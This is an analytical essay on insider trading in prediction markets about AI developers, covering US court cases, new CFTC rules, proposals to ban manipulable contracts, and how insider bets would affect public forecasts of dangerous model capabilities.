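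The Act creates a further difficulty for people who bet on their own decisions. Dechert's *The CFTC, Prediction Markets and Event Contracts* quotes the Act's definition of an "excluded commodity", which includes an event "beyond the control of the parties to the relevant contract". If an executive bets on the date of an announcement they control, the event may not meet this definition. It is unclear how a court would treat such a bet, since the same contract would be ordinary between two outsiders.

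### The Van Dyke and Spagnuolo cases

In April 2026, US prosecutors brought the first criminal case over insider trading on a prediction market. The defendant, Gannon Ken Van Dyke, is an Army master sergeant who took part in the raid that captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January. *Opening statements in trial of soldier who allegedly bet on Nicolás Maduro's ouster* (Fisher, 2026) reports that he allegedly spent about $33,000 on Polymarket contracts, including one on whether Maduro would be out by 31 January. He allegedly made more than $400,000. If he held the shares until they paid out, he would have paid an average of less than 8 cents each.

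Van Dyke has pleaded not guilty, and his lawyer says the bets broke no laws. The charges include commodities fraud, wire fraud, theft of nonpublic government information and using confidential government information for personal gain. The CFTC has also sued him. In August a judge let the agency argue against his request to dismiss the criminal charges, according to Law360's *CFTC Weighs In On Criminal Case Over Soldier's Maduro Bet*. The two sides picked a jury on 7 December and expected to make opening statements the next day.

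Prosecutors told the court that the crime was "not novel", because Van Dyke had promised to keep information confidential and then used it to make money. They say he had signed at least two agreements not to disclose details of his operations. Promising not to disclose information is not quite the same as promising not to use it, and this distinction could also come up with AI developers' confidentiality agreements. A developer can avoid arguments over it by having staff and evaluators promise not to disclose or use confidential information.

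The trial may also address whether Polymarket's contracts are swaps, a question that was left for trial, according to *Van Dyke Polymarket Trial Set to Open Over Maduro Capture Bets* (Tupikova, 2026). If they are not swaps, the commodities fraud charge could be harder to sustain. The charges about government information do not obviously depend on the answer, but prosecutors could not bring them against someone who had used a private company's launch plan. The swap question therefore matters more for an AI company's staff than for a soldier.

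The case against Spagnuolo, the Google engineer, is closer to one over a bet on a model launch because the information belonged to a private employer. The fraud charges rest on the theory that an employee who secretly bets using an employer's confidential data deceives the employer. Wire fraud does not require a swap, so that charge could survive even if Polymarket's contracts turned out not to be swaps.

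Wire fraud requires the victim to have lost money or property, and Spagnuolo's lawyers argue that the search data had no commercial value to Google. A similar argument has worked before in New York. In 2025 a federal appeals court overturned the wire fraud conviction of Nathaniel Chastain, who had worked for the digital-art marketplace OpenSea, because the trial judge had told the jury that the information he traded on did not need to have commercial value to the company.

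It would probably be easier to argue that a model's launch date is valuable, since a competitor could use it to time its own release. The result of a dangerous-capability test is harder to classify. It might help a competitor or affect the share price, but a company might also keep it secret mainly for security reasons, which would strengthen the defence's case.

If the court accepts Spagnuolo's other argument, that the bets were foreign gambling, it could become much harder to prosecute AI company staff in London or Zurich. Their employers could still dismiss them.

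### New rules and bills

The CFTC finished two rules in late 2026. The first, approved on 23 November, requires the exchanges it regulates to report more about their traders and contracts. *The CFTC Made Prediction Markets Permanent. Now Every Trader Gets a File* (Gayed, 2026) explains that an exchange will have to send the commission a daily file with each trader's name, occupation and employer. The file must also name anyone who guarantees the account or has at least a 10% financial interest in it.

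This would let investigators search for everyone at Anthropic who had bet on an Anthropic contract, instead of starting from suspicious trades. Seward & Kissel's *CFTC Publishes Notice of Proposed Rulemaking for Prediction Markets* notes that the commission considers this information particularly important for detecting insider trading. But a contractor may give the name of a staffing agency, and a friend who trades on a tip will give an unrelated employer. The 10% rule would catch an employee who put up half the money for a friend's bet, but only if the friend reported it. The requirement would not cover wallets on Polymarket's international platform.

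Exchanges have twelve months from the rule's publication to start sending these files, so the first may not arrive until about the end of November 2027. Reports on how each contract was settled, which must identify the exact source of the result, are due earlier. Other parts of the rule take effect on 29 January 2027, which *CFTC Finalises Event Contract Data Reporting Rule* (Tupikova, 2026) gives as the date for the move to the new reporting system. Settlement reports could expose mistakes such as the Kalshi rules that named OpenAI as the source for a contract about Anthropic.

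The second rule, approved on 4 December, governs whether exchanges may list contracts involving terrorism, assassination, war, gaming or activity illegal under federal or state law. EconoTimes' *CFTC Establishes 90-Day Review Process for Certain Event Contracts* (2026) reports that the CFTC can review such a contract for 90 days and block it if it is contrary to the public interest. Gayed's *The CFTC Just Wrote the Prediction-Market Rulebook* (2026) adds that the contract's settlement must depend on the listed activity itself, and that the rule takes effect 60 days after publication.

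A model launch or a safeguard declaration falls in none of these categories, so the new review would not normally apply. A contract on whether thieves will steal a developer's model might qualify, because the theft would be illegal. Akin Gump's *CFTC Proposes New Framework for Regulating Prediction Markets* lists manipulation, leaks and misuse by insiders among the factors in the CFTC's June proposal. Those are the main risks of a contract on a safeguard declaration, but the commission would weigh them under this procedure only for contracts in a listed category. For other contracts, it has to rely on exchanges' general duty not to list contracts that are easy to manipulate.

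In October the CFTC also proposed to add event contracts to its definition of a swap (Tupikova, 2026, *CFTC Carves Licensed Sportsbooks Out of the Swap Definition*). The change would strengthen future cases under Rule 180.1, but probably would not settle the argument over Van Dyke and Spagnuolo's earlier bets. Federal appeals courts still disagree about whether event contracts fall under federal commodities law, and New York's attorney general sued Polymarket in September, alleging that it is an illegal gambling business.

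In August, Macey and Enriques counted at least eight bills introduced in Congress on insider trading in prediction markets. Two of them, both called the Public Integrity in Financial Prediction Markets Act, would prohibit federal officials and staff from trading on material nonpublic information. They would not cover an AI developer's employees, but they could cover an official who knew in advance about the government directive that led Anthropic to suspend Claude Fable 5. Bills that have not passed when this Congress ends in early January will lapse.

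### The case for banning contracts instead of traders

Macey and Enriques, two law professors, think lawmakers should not copy stock-market rules for prediction markets. Stock markets direct savings to companies, so insider trading there can raise the cost of capital and discourage firms from producing valuable information. Prediction markets don't finance anything, and their main product is the probability implied by the price, which usually becomes more accurate when people trade on better information. They would therefore leave alone traders who obtained their information lawfully and punish only real breaches of confidence.

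They are much stricter about contracts they call corruption-prone, whose outcome a trader can materially influence, personally or through other people. They want exchanges and the CFTC to refuse these contracts, following an old rule in insurance law. People can insure the life of someone whose death would harm them, but not the life of a stranger, since that would give them a reason to want the stranger dead. The law tries to prevent the murder by refusing to recognise the policy, rather than relying on prosecution afterwards.

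The argument for light enforcement rests partly on the small size of prediction markets. Macey and Enriques put the value of all outstanding contracts on Polymarket's and Kalshi's US platforms at under $500 million, against about $60 trillion for US public shares. But prediction markets are growing quickly. Gayed cites US trading volume of $120.7 billion for October 2026 alone, almost five times the roughly $25 billion that Macey and Enriques give for regulated exchanges in all of 2025. The two totals may not count trades in the same way, and volume is not the same as money at stake, but the argument from size is still weaker than it was.

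Their proposal would not help an AI company employee who bets on a secret launch date. They accept that misappropriation can harm a company when a contract concerns a corporate event, and they would apply Rule 180.1 to such contracts much as securities law applies to shares. They disagree mainly with people who would ban all trading on nonpublic information, including trading by outsiders who found it through honest research.

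The proposal could have a larger effect on which AI contracts exist. A contract on the words an executive will use in a launch video is an obvious candidate for exclusion, because the executive can decide the outcome simply by choosing what to say. A contract on whether a company will make a safeguard declaration by Friday also depends on a few identifiable people. A contract on which company will lead a ranking next year is much harder for one trader to control, because the result depends on many rival developers.

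It is hard to decide which contracts an exchange should refuse, because most contracts about a company depend on somebody's decision. The professors say that a mere possibility of misconduct is not enough reason to refuse one. They also argue that little is lost when an exchange refuses a contract with little social value. That argument is easier to accept for a contract on the words in a launch video than for one on whether a developer will declare its model dangerous, since the public has a stronger reason to want the second forecast.

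Exchanges could get some of the same benefit by barring people from trading on outcomes they can influence, as Kalshi and Polymarket already do. Macey and Enriques' approach does not rely on finding those people, which is a serious advantage on an anonymous platform. But if a US exchange refuses to list a contract, a platform abroad may list it instead.

### Four traders

#### An employee who bets on a launch

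Suppose an engineer at OpenAI sees in the internal calendar that a model will launch on Thursday and buys Yes on a Polymarket contract about the launch. The engineer has broken Polymarket's rules and OpenAI's policy, and the facts fit misappropriation closely. Prosecutors would still have to show that the law they used covered the contract, and that the engineer had acted on the calendar rather than on public rumours. Internal access records and the time of the purchase would be the most useful evidence.

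If the engineer had seen nothing confidential, only the technology press, the bet would probably be lawful, but it would still break the exchanges' rule on contracts tied to an employer. The rule may seem harsh here, but it means the exchanges don't have to argue about what the engineer had read.

#### An evaluator who bets on a safeguard declaration

An employee of an outside evaluator could find that a new Anthropic model gives unusually good help with biological weapons, then buy Yes on a contract about whether Anthropic will declare stronger safeguards by the end of the month. The employee doesn't work for Anthropic, so a ban on trading contracts tied to one's employer might not apply. An automated employment check could miss the trade for the same reason, unless the exchange kept a list of each developer's evaluators.

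The stronger case would rest on the confidentiality agreement and the evaluator's influence. The bet is a clear breach of duty if the agreement bans any personal use of the test results, but if it bans only disclosure, the defence has the argument described above. The evaluator could also make the declaration more likely by making the finding sound more alarming in the report to Anthropic. The exchanges' rules against trading with influence cover that risk even if the report is honest.

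#### A friend who was tipped off

An engineer might tell a friend about an upcoming launch, and the friend might then bet on it. In securities law, the Supreme Court's decision in *Dirks v. SEC* makes the friend liable only if the engineer breached a duty in return for some benefit and the friend knew or should have known this. Macey and Enriques note that the benefit does not have to be money. A tip meant as a gift, or given in return for a favour, could therefore count. The case for liability is weaker if the engineer carelessly mentioned the launch over dinner, and a stranger who overheard the two of them on a train would probably be free to trade.

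Those precedents come from the stock market, and it is uncertain how closely courts will follow them for event contracts. Polymarket bans only illegal tips, so it is also uncertain whether its ban would apply. Either way, OpenAI could dismiss the engineer for revealing the date, but it would have no such power over the friend.

#### A play-money trader

An Anthropic employee who has read a draft safeguard declaration might bet Ṁ500 on Manifold. Because only mana, Manifold's play money, is at stake, the question is unlikely to count as a swap, and the employee gains nothing that a regulator would normally ask them to repay. Manifold's past statements suggest that its staff might welcome the information the bet reveals.

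Anthropic might see it differently. If a question has nine traders and its probability suddenly jumps from 10% to 60%, a journalist or a competitor could infer that an announcement is coming. The employee might then have leaked confidential information through the trade, even without making any money. A company that worries about leaks as well as personal profit should therefore cover play money in its policy too.

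## Effects on forecasts of dangerous capability

When an employee bets on an upcoming safety announcement, the trade leaks a company secret and improves a public forecast. If the secret is that a new model could help someone build a weapon, the public has a strong interest in learning this early. How much the forecast helps depends on when the employee bets, how the betting affects others who hold information, and how closely the announcement reflects the actual danger.

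### The argument for letting insiders trade

Robin Hanson, who devised the logarithmic market scoring rule, has long defended insider trading on prediction markets. *Prediction markets have an inescapable insider trading problem* quotes him in 2024 as saying that if the point is accurate prices, "you definitely want to allow insiders to trade", even if other people then stop betting. He repeated the argument in April 2026, after prosecutors charged the soldier who had bet on Maduro's capture, telling Roytburg (2026) that "the purpose of the market is to inform decisions" (*Kalshi and Polymarket are racing to ban insider trading*).

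The argument for letting insiders trade is that someone who knows the answer will buy until the price is closer to the truth, and anyone can then read that price for free. If insiders don't trade, their knowledge stays inside the company until the company chooses to publish it. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Prediction Markets Need Informed Traders* (2026) also argues that people who never trade benefit, but it still favors banning bets that breach a duty of confidence.

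This argument is strongest when the secret concerns a danger. Suppose staff at an AI developer find that an unreleased model is very good at breaking into hospital computer systems. The developer may prefer to say nothing until launch, but hospitals and software companies could use a few weeks' notice. A rising price on a safeguard declaration would give them that notice without revealing the model's methods to attackers. An employee could bet without giving a name or persuading a journalist, and the money at stake would give other people a reason to take the bet seriously.

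Hanson compares betting with journalism. Society accepts that reporters publish things organisations want to hide, so he thinks a law that bars government employees from prediction markets should also bar them from talking to reporters. But the two differ in important ways. A reporter can look at the test results, ask the company for its side and leave out dangerous details, whereas a bet conveys only a direction and an amount. A hospital that sees a price of 60% still doesn't know which software to fix. However, some employees who would never risk speaking to a reporter might place a bet.

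Hanson thinks organisations should be allowed to protect their secrets through contracts, but he objects to US rules that extend insider trading law to everyone who has promised to keep a secret. On that view, OpenAI could still dismiss an employee for betting, but the law would not treat every broken promise of secrecy as market fraud.

Stock market evidence gives some idea of how much insiders improve a price. Hanson estimates that half of the price move on a major company announcement happens before the news is public, and that insiders cause half of that early move. If the same held for a contract that went from 20 cents to a dollar, the price would reach 60 cents before the announcement, and insiders would account for 20 cents of that 40-cent rise. Akey, Grégoire and Martineau (2019), in *Price Revelation from Insider Trading*, measured the effect more directly by studying traders who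 hacked newswires between 2010 and 2015 to read companies' earnings news before its release. The hackers' trades caused 15% more of the news to enter prices early. Market makers responded by widening their spreads.

### Who makes prediction markets accurate

*Prediction Market Accuracy* (2026), by Gómez-Cram, Guo, Jensen and Kung, examines the source of Polymarket's accuracy. It uses every transaction from 2023 to 2025, covering 1.72 million accounts, 210,322 markets and $13.76 billion in volume. According to the Jerusalem Post, these markets covered 98,906 separate events, as one election or product launch can have several markets.

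The researchers' main test, which Nechepurenko describes in detail, compared each account's profit with what it would have made by choosing sides at random. They kept the event, price, size and time of each bet and randomised only whether the account bought or sold. All of an account's bets on one event changed direction together, because someone who buys Yes on Trump and No on Harris is in effect making a single bet. They repeated this 10,000 times per account. An account counted as skilled if its actual profit beat at least 95% of the random versions.

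| Group | Share of accounts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Skilled winners | 3.14% | Profit too large for chance to explain easily |
| Lucky winners | 29.0% | Profit within the range of chance |
| Unlucky losers | 61.4% | Loss within the range of chance |
| Unskilled losers | 6.4% | Loss too large for chance to explain easily |
| Market makers | 0.1% | Classified separately, by how they post offers |

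The 54,477 skilled accounts and the market makers together took more than 30% of all gains. The skilled accounts' orders predicted both the next price change and the final outcome. Gomez-Cram writes in *How are prediction markets like Polymarket more accurate than Wall Street analysts?* that these accounts also react to news the moment it arrives. According to Macey and Enriques, the crowd supplied about 70% of the volume but almost none of the information.

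The figure of 3.14% proves little by itself, because a 5% cut-off will label some lucky accounts skilled even if nobody has any skill. Better evidence is that 44% of the accounts that passed on one set of events passed again on another, compared with about 5% expected from luck alone. A parallel test on mutual funds gave roughly 10%. About 60% of the lucky winners lost money on the second set of events. Profit was also a poor guide to skill, since only 12% of the top earners passed the test.

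A trader can be skilled in this sense without knowing what will happen. Quantpedia's *Who Profits from Prediction Markets?* presents research in which who made money depended on getting a good price rather than picking the right side. Automated traders in that research picked the right side only 49.9% of the time. Someone who always buys a cent or two below fair value could also pass Gómez-Cram and co-authors' test, because reversing those trades would turn bargains into losses. But Gómez-Cram and co-authors also find that skilled accounts' orders predict later prices, which suggests that at least some of these traders had better information.

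Most of the skilled accounts were probably not insiders. They traded in 78 markets on average, and an employee with one company's secrets would have no special advantage in most of those.

#### The suspected insider accounts

The researchers used a separate rule to flag one-time bettors. These were accounts that opened within the seven days before an event, traded only on that event, stopped once it resolved, and had at least $1,000 in both volume and profit. The 1,950 flagged accounts made $15,013 on average, or about $29 million in total, but the median was $2,758.

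Stephanie, in *Polymarket's "smart money" is just 3% of users, study finds*, reports that these accounts moved prices 7 to 12 times as much per dollar as skilled traders did, which is what one would expect from Hanson's argument. The flagged accounts' buying also predicted final outcomes, but this is nearly automatic, because the rule flags only accounts that made a profit and most of those must have backed the winning side. More trading by these accounts did not significantly reduce the error in prices.

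In June the researchers revised the paper and instead looked for implausibly good records in markets where insiders were likely, suspicious timing, and a willingness to buy at almost any price. Macey and Enriques report that the new criteria identified 967 likely insider accounts in 6% of markets, with 0.2% of the volume and 1.3% of the profits. Insiders found in so few markets cannot be the main reason for Polymarket's general accuracy. However, the criteria surely missed some insiders, especially those who used an old account or kept their bets small.

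These averages are much weaker evidence about AI contracts, because sport, politics and cryptocurrency made up about 90% of the volume and technology was one of several categories that shared the rest. Dozens of people at an AI developer may know next week's launch date, whereas nobody at an exchange knows next month's Bitcoin price. Insiders could therefore have a large effect on the few markets about AI companies while barely affecting the overall figures. The researchers have not published a breakdown by category that would settle this.

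Contracts on company earnings are a closer comparison, since staff know the results before the public does. In another paper, Gómez-Cram and his colleagues found that Polymarket prices correctly predicted 78% of these outcomes a day before the announcement, compared with 62% for Wall Street analysts. But traders can study years of quarterly results, and no such records exist for a developer's first declaration that a model has crossed a dangerous threshold.

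### Late warnings

Even a very accurate forecast can arrive too late to use. In military markets, winning long shots outnumbered losing ones mainly in the last twelve hours before the close, and the 13 suspicious wallets that bet on OpenAI's browser appeared within 40 hours of the launch. A security team could call in extra staff in twelve hours, but a health ministry would need months to change how laboratories screen orders for dangerous DNA.

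Insiders have good reasons to wait before trading. The company's plans are less likely to change in the last few days, the insiders' money is tied up for less time, and a contract on whether something will happen by a deadline is often cheapest when other traders have nearly given up on it happening. Where trading late is most profitable, the market's warnings therefore tend to come late.

Some people, such as safety researchers, learn about a danger much earlier because they see test results before anyone sets a launch date. METR thought it plausible that Anthropic had crossed its AI research threshold by 15 July 2026, almost four months before the company declared it. Someone who acted on that evidence in the summer could have profited from a contract with a distant deadline. But most of the researchers who had studied the evidence leaned towards thinking Anthropic had not crossed the threshold,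 so their bets might have pushed the price down. Early information is usually less certain, even when insiders can trade on it.

A warning spreads faster when traders copy the bets of suspected insiders. On Polymarket, bots and large traders have followed wallets that appeared to belong to military insiders. David Szakonyi, a co-founder of the Anti-Corruption Data Collective, said this amplifies a leak in a way that is "impossible to contain". That is plainly bad for a military operation, but a warning about an AI model is partly meant to spread. Competitors and criminals can also read the price, however.

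A price can also serve as a warning only if someone notices it and trusts it. On a thinly traded question, a sudden jump could come from an employee or from an outsider who misread a headline, so an official would be rash to act on it without checking. Heavier trading would help, but few people bet on the questions that would give useful warnings. Asterisk's *Are prediction markets good for anything* (2026) reports that sports betting accounts for roughly 90% of Kalshi's volume.

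### Whether other traders stay

Outsiders who expect to lose to insiders may stop trading. Hanson replies that they should. He tells his students that anyone who can't spot the fool at a poker table should leave, and in his 2024 remark he accepts that some people will leave the market. He thinks the price is more accurate as long as the insiders keep trading.

Skilled outsiders who study public evidence about a model make their money from less informed traders. If those traders leave, or if insiders take most of the winnings, careful research stops being profitable. The price may then be very accurate on the last day but poor for the two months before it.

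A forecast's error is often measured as the square of the gap between the forecast and the result, where Yes counts as 1 and No as 0. In a hypothetical 60-day contract that resolves Yes, if outside analysts hold the price at 60% throughout, the error is 0.4², or 0.16, every day. If the analysts instead leave because of insiders, the price might stay at 40% for 59 days and jump to 95% on the last. The final error would fall to 0.0025, but the average over the whole period would rise to about 0.35. A journalist who checked only the closing price would miss that rise and conclude that insiders had made the market far more accurate.

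There is little sign that traders in general are leaving prediction markets. The Jerusalem Post reports that Polymarket's monthly active accounts grew from about 1,600 in December 2023 to more than 519,000 two years later, and suspected insiders took only a small share of the profits. But most of those customers bet on sport, politics or cryptocurrency. Traders who specialise in AI launches face insiders far more often, and nobody seems to have measured whether these specialists are leaving.

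Which outsiders remain may matter less. *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* (2026) found that Kalshi's election price did not reflect its traders' political leanings, which fits the view that well-informed traders set the price regardless of who else is betting. However, the paper also notes that Kalshi's price closely tracked those of Polymarket, the Betfair exchange and the bookmakers, so the information may have come from elsewhere. A small contract on a safety declaration would usually have no larger market to follow.

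A sponsor could fund an automated market maker to replace the amateur traders who leave. *Crowd Prediction Systems* (2024) found that markets using Hanson's logarithmic market scoring rule forecast better than order books, especially on questions with little activity. If a sponsor risked at most $50,000 on a contract that opened at 10%, an employee who moved the price to 60% would make about $39,000 if the contract resolved Yes. The subsidy would attract information without amateurs having to lose money to insiders. But the sponsor would also be paying staff to break their confidentiality agreements, which a government or charity could hardly do openly.

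*Insider Trading and Prediction Markets* (Hanson, 2007) discusses a gentler remedy for stock markets, which is to make well-informed traders announce each trade, perhaps an hour before dealing with ordinary people. This would remove most of the insiders' advantage and still let their knowledge reach the price. It could work at an AI developer that allowed its staff to bet, but employees who bet in breach of company rules would not announce their trades.

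### Secrecy inside companies

Leaks can also lead companies to share information with fewer employees, which leaves less to leak. Hanson's 2007 paper describes how companies already limit important information to the people who need it, partly because of insider trading rules. Prediction markets give AI developers another reason to do so.

Suppose 100 employees can see the results of a dangerous-capability test, and each has a 1% chance of leaking information through a bet in a given year. The chance of at least one leak that year is 63%. If the company limits access to 20 people, the chance falls to 18%. But 80 fewer people can spot a mistake in the test, argue that the result is more alarming than managers think, or give an informed answer in a staff survey. Over several years, the restriction could worsen both the public price and the company's own judgment.

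No developer is publicly known to have restricted safety results because of prediction markets. Anthropic and OpenAI both gave outside evaluators more access in 2026, in the months after OpenAI dismissed an employee and the Google engineer was charged, which is weak evidence against such an effect. Developers also have much bigger reasons for secrecy, such as competition and the risk of model theft. Any effect of prediction markets on access therefore remains speculative, though a large scandal involving an evaluator could change that quickly.

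Individual employees have a more immediate incentive to delay reporting a worrying result, because they can profit from it only while other traders don't know. Telling colleagues, the press or a regulator first could move the price, so a researcher would make more money by buying slowly and speaking up afterwards. The insiders who bet on the extinction statement went further and agreed to hold the price down while they bought.

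Competition among insiders may make the price move sooner, but it gives nobody a reason to speak.

The market's effect depends on what an employee with inside knowledge would have done without it. If a researcher would have reported a result on Monday but waits until Thursday to finish buying, the company learns of it three days late. If the researcher would have said nothing to outsiders, the bet gives the public information it would otherwise lack. An employee who can influence the company's decision might also change it to win the bet, and the price would then reflect the employee's bet as much as the model's abilities.

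### Forecasting a declaration and forecasting danger

Even if insiders' trades made the market's forecast of a declaration perfectly accurate, the public would still have to work out how dangerous the model was. A hypothetical example shows how much the forecast can differ from the actual danger.

Suppose there is a 30% chance that a model is dangerous. The company declares that stronger safeguards are necessary in 80% of the cases where the model is dangerous and, as a precaution, in 20% of the cases where it isn't. The chance of a declaration is

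0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.24 + 0.14 = 38%.

An insider who knows that the declaration is coming moves the price from 38% to nearly 100%. By Bayes' rule, the chance that the model is dangerous rises to 0.24/0.38, or 63%. If the insider knows that no declaration is coming, the price falls to nearly zero and the chance of danger drops to 0.06/0.62, or about 10%. In both cases, the price leaves almost no doubt about the declaration, but a careful reader is still quite unsure whether the model is dangerous.

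The result depends on the company's habits. In every row of the table below, the chance of danger before any news is 30%. The last column shows how much the expected squared error of a forecast of danger falls once a reader knows for certain whether the company will make a declaration.

| Company | Declares if dangerous | Declares if not | Chance of a declaration | Danger if it declares | Danger if it doesn't | Error removed |
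|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 80% | 20% | 38% | 63% | 10% | 32% |
| Lax | 30% | 2% | 10% | 87% | 23% | 18% |
| Very cautious | 98% | 70% | 78% | 38% | 3% | 10% |

The lax company rarely makes a declaration without cause, so its declarations are a reason for concern. When it makes none, the chance of danger falls only from 30% to 23%. The very cautious company's declarations are weak evidence of danger, but if it decides that a model needs no extra protection, the model is very probably safe. In the original example, a perfect forecast of the declaration removes less than a third of the error in the forecast of danger.

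Sometimes a price that better predicts the company's declaration misleads readers about the danger. In the original example, there is a 6% chance that the model is dangerous and the company makes no declaration. An evaluator who knew both facts would buy No, because the contract pays Yes only if the company makes a declaration. The price would fall towards zero, and readers would lower their estimate of the danger from 30% to about 10%, even though the model was dangerous. There is also a 14% chance that the company makes a precautionary declaration about a harmless model, in which case the price would rise and readers would raise their estimate. On average, readers still do better with the information than without it, provided they know the company's habits in making declarations.

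Readers rarely know how cautious a company is about making declarations. An outsider who is certain that a declaration is coming, but can't tell whether the company is lax or very cautious, could put the probability that the model is dangerous anywhere from 38% to 87%. More insider trading on the declaration would not narrow that range. A company's habits can also change. Anthropic applied its ASL-3 safeguards in 2025 before it had determined that the model needed them, and a company under pressure after an accident might start making declarations about every model. The market price of a contract on a declaration would then rise even if the models were no more dangerous.

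The public would learn even less about what a model can do from contracts on its release date, even if they forecast the date perfectly, because a delay can result from a safety problem, a shortage of computing power or a marketing plan.

### Asking staff and evaluators

Insiders' knowledge can reach other people without anyone breaking a promise. Companies can survey their staff, run internal markets for them, or let outside evaluators see the evidence and publish a report, and each method can address a model's abilities directly.

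#### Internal markets

Cowgill and Zitzewitz (2015) studied internal prediction markets at Google, Ford and an unnamed basic materials conglomerate. The markets had few traders and weak incentives, but their forecasts had up to 25% lower mean squared error than those of the companies' own experts. Collins notes in *Prediction markets* that Google's questions included product launch dates, which are also a popular subject of public bets on AI developers.

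Google's markets had an optimism bias, which shrank as traders gained experience. In earlier work on the same markets, Cowgill and Zitzewitz, with Justin Wolfers, found that new employees were especially likely to bet optimistically, and that the bias was stronger on days when Google's share price was rising. At an AI developer, optimism could mean expecting launches to be on time and models to be safe. A fast-growing company with many recent hires and a rising valuation would be likely to have this bias.

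Hanson wrote in 2007 that serious trials of prediction markets within companies had produced mixed results. Some covered uninteresting questions or attracted too few people, and some markets were only marginally more accurate than the methods companies already used. Middle managers tended to be unenthusiastic, perhaps because a visible price removes the advantage of knowing something others don't. But the company supplies everyone's stakes, so employees lose none of their own money, and it can hide the price from traders if it worries about leaks.

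An internal market's greatest advantage for safety is that it can cover results the public will never see. Staff could bet on whether the next model will help untrained volunteers complete more than half the steps of a laboratory procedure. The price would be a forecast of capability, and the company could settle the question from its own test, without disputes over the wording of an announcement. But the public would benefit only if the company published the price, and employees who own company shares might not want an alarming price to appear.

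#### Staff surveys

Anthropic has used staff surveys to help decide whether its models can automate AI research. It surveyed 16 employees for the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, the technical report published with the model in February 2026. None of them thought that better tools could turn the model into a replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months. Their estimates of how much the model raised their productivity ranged from 30% to 700%.

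Sixteen people is a very small sample. Even if 17% of all technical staff would have said yes, there is about a one in twenty chance that a random sample of 16 would include none of them. The wide range of productivity estimates also suggests that the respondents understood the question differently or found it very hard to answer.

People are poor judges of their own speed. In an experiment that METR published in 2025, experienced software developers thought AI tools had made them 20% faster when they had taken 19% longer. Those tools are now well out of date, but the experiment is still a good reason to distrust self-reports. Anthropic's employees may also know that answering yes could delay a launch or trigger expensive safeguards, and many own shares in the company. Unlike traders, they lose nothing if their answers are wrong.

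A larger, anonymous survey could reduce some of these problems. Asking for a probability rather than a yes or no would capture the doubts of someone who thinks there is a 30% chance, and the company could later score the answers against what happened. The survey would also include colleagues who are reluctant to bet or don't know how to trade.

#### Reports by embedded evaluators

Evaluators can explain their judgments, but a market price doesn't show traders' reasons. When METR wrote that Anthropic might already have crossed its research threshold by July, readers could see what kind of evidence METR had used and how unsure it was. A trader with the same doubts could have expressed them only by buying a few shares.

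However, evaluators depend on the developer for access and may worry about losing it. There are few of them, their reports take weeks, and the developer can limit what they publish, as Anthropic did with METR's evidence. METR's November findings appeared only five days before Anthropic's own declaration, so the report gave the public little more notice than a suspicious bet might have.

Earlier publication would make the reports more useful as warnings. A developer could let its evaluators publish their estimate of the probability that a model has reached a threshold as soon as they have it, and give the full reasons later. If it did this for every major model, outsiders could compare the estimates with the company's declarations and begin to judge how cautious it was. They would then have a better idea of how much to worry when the price of a contract on a declaration rose.
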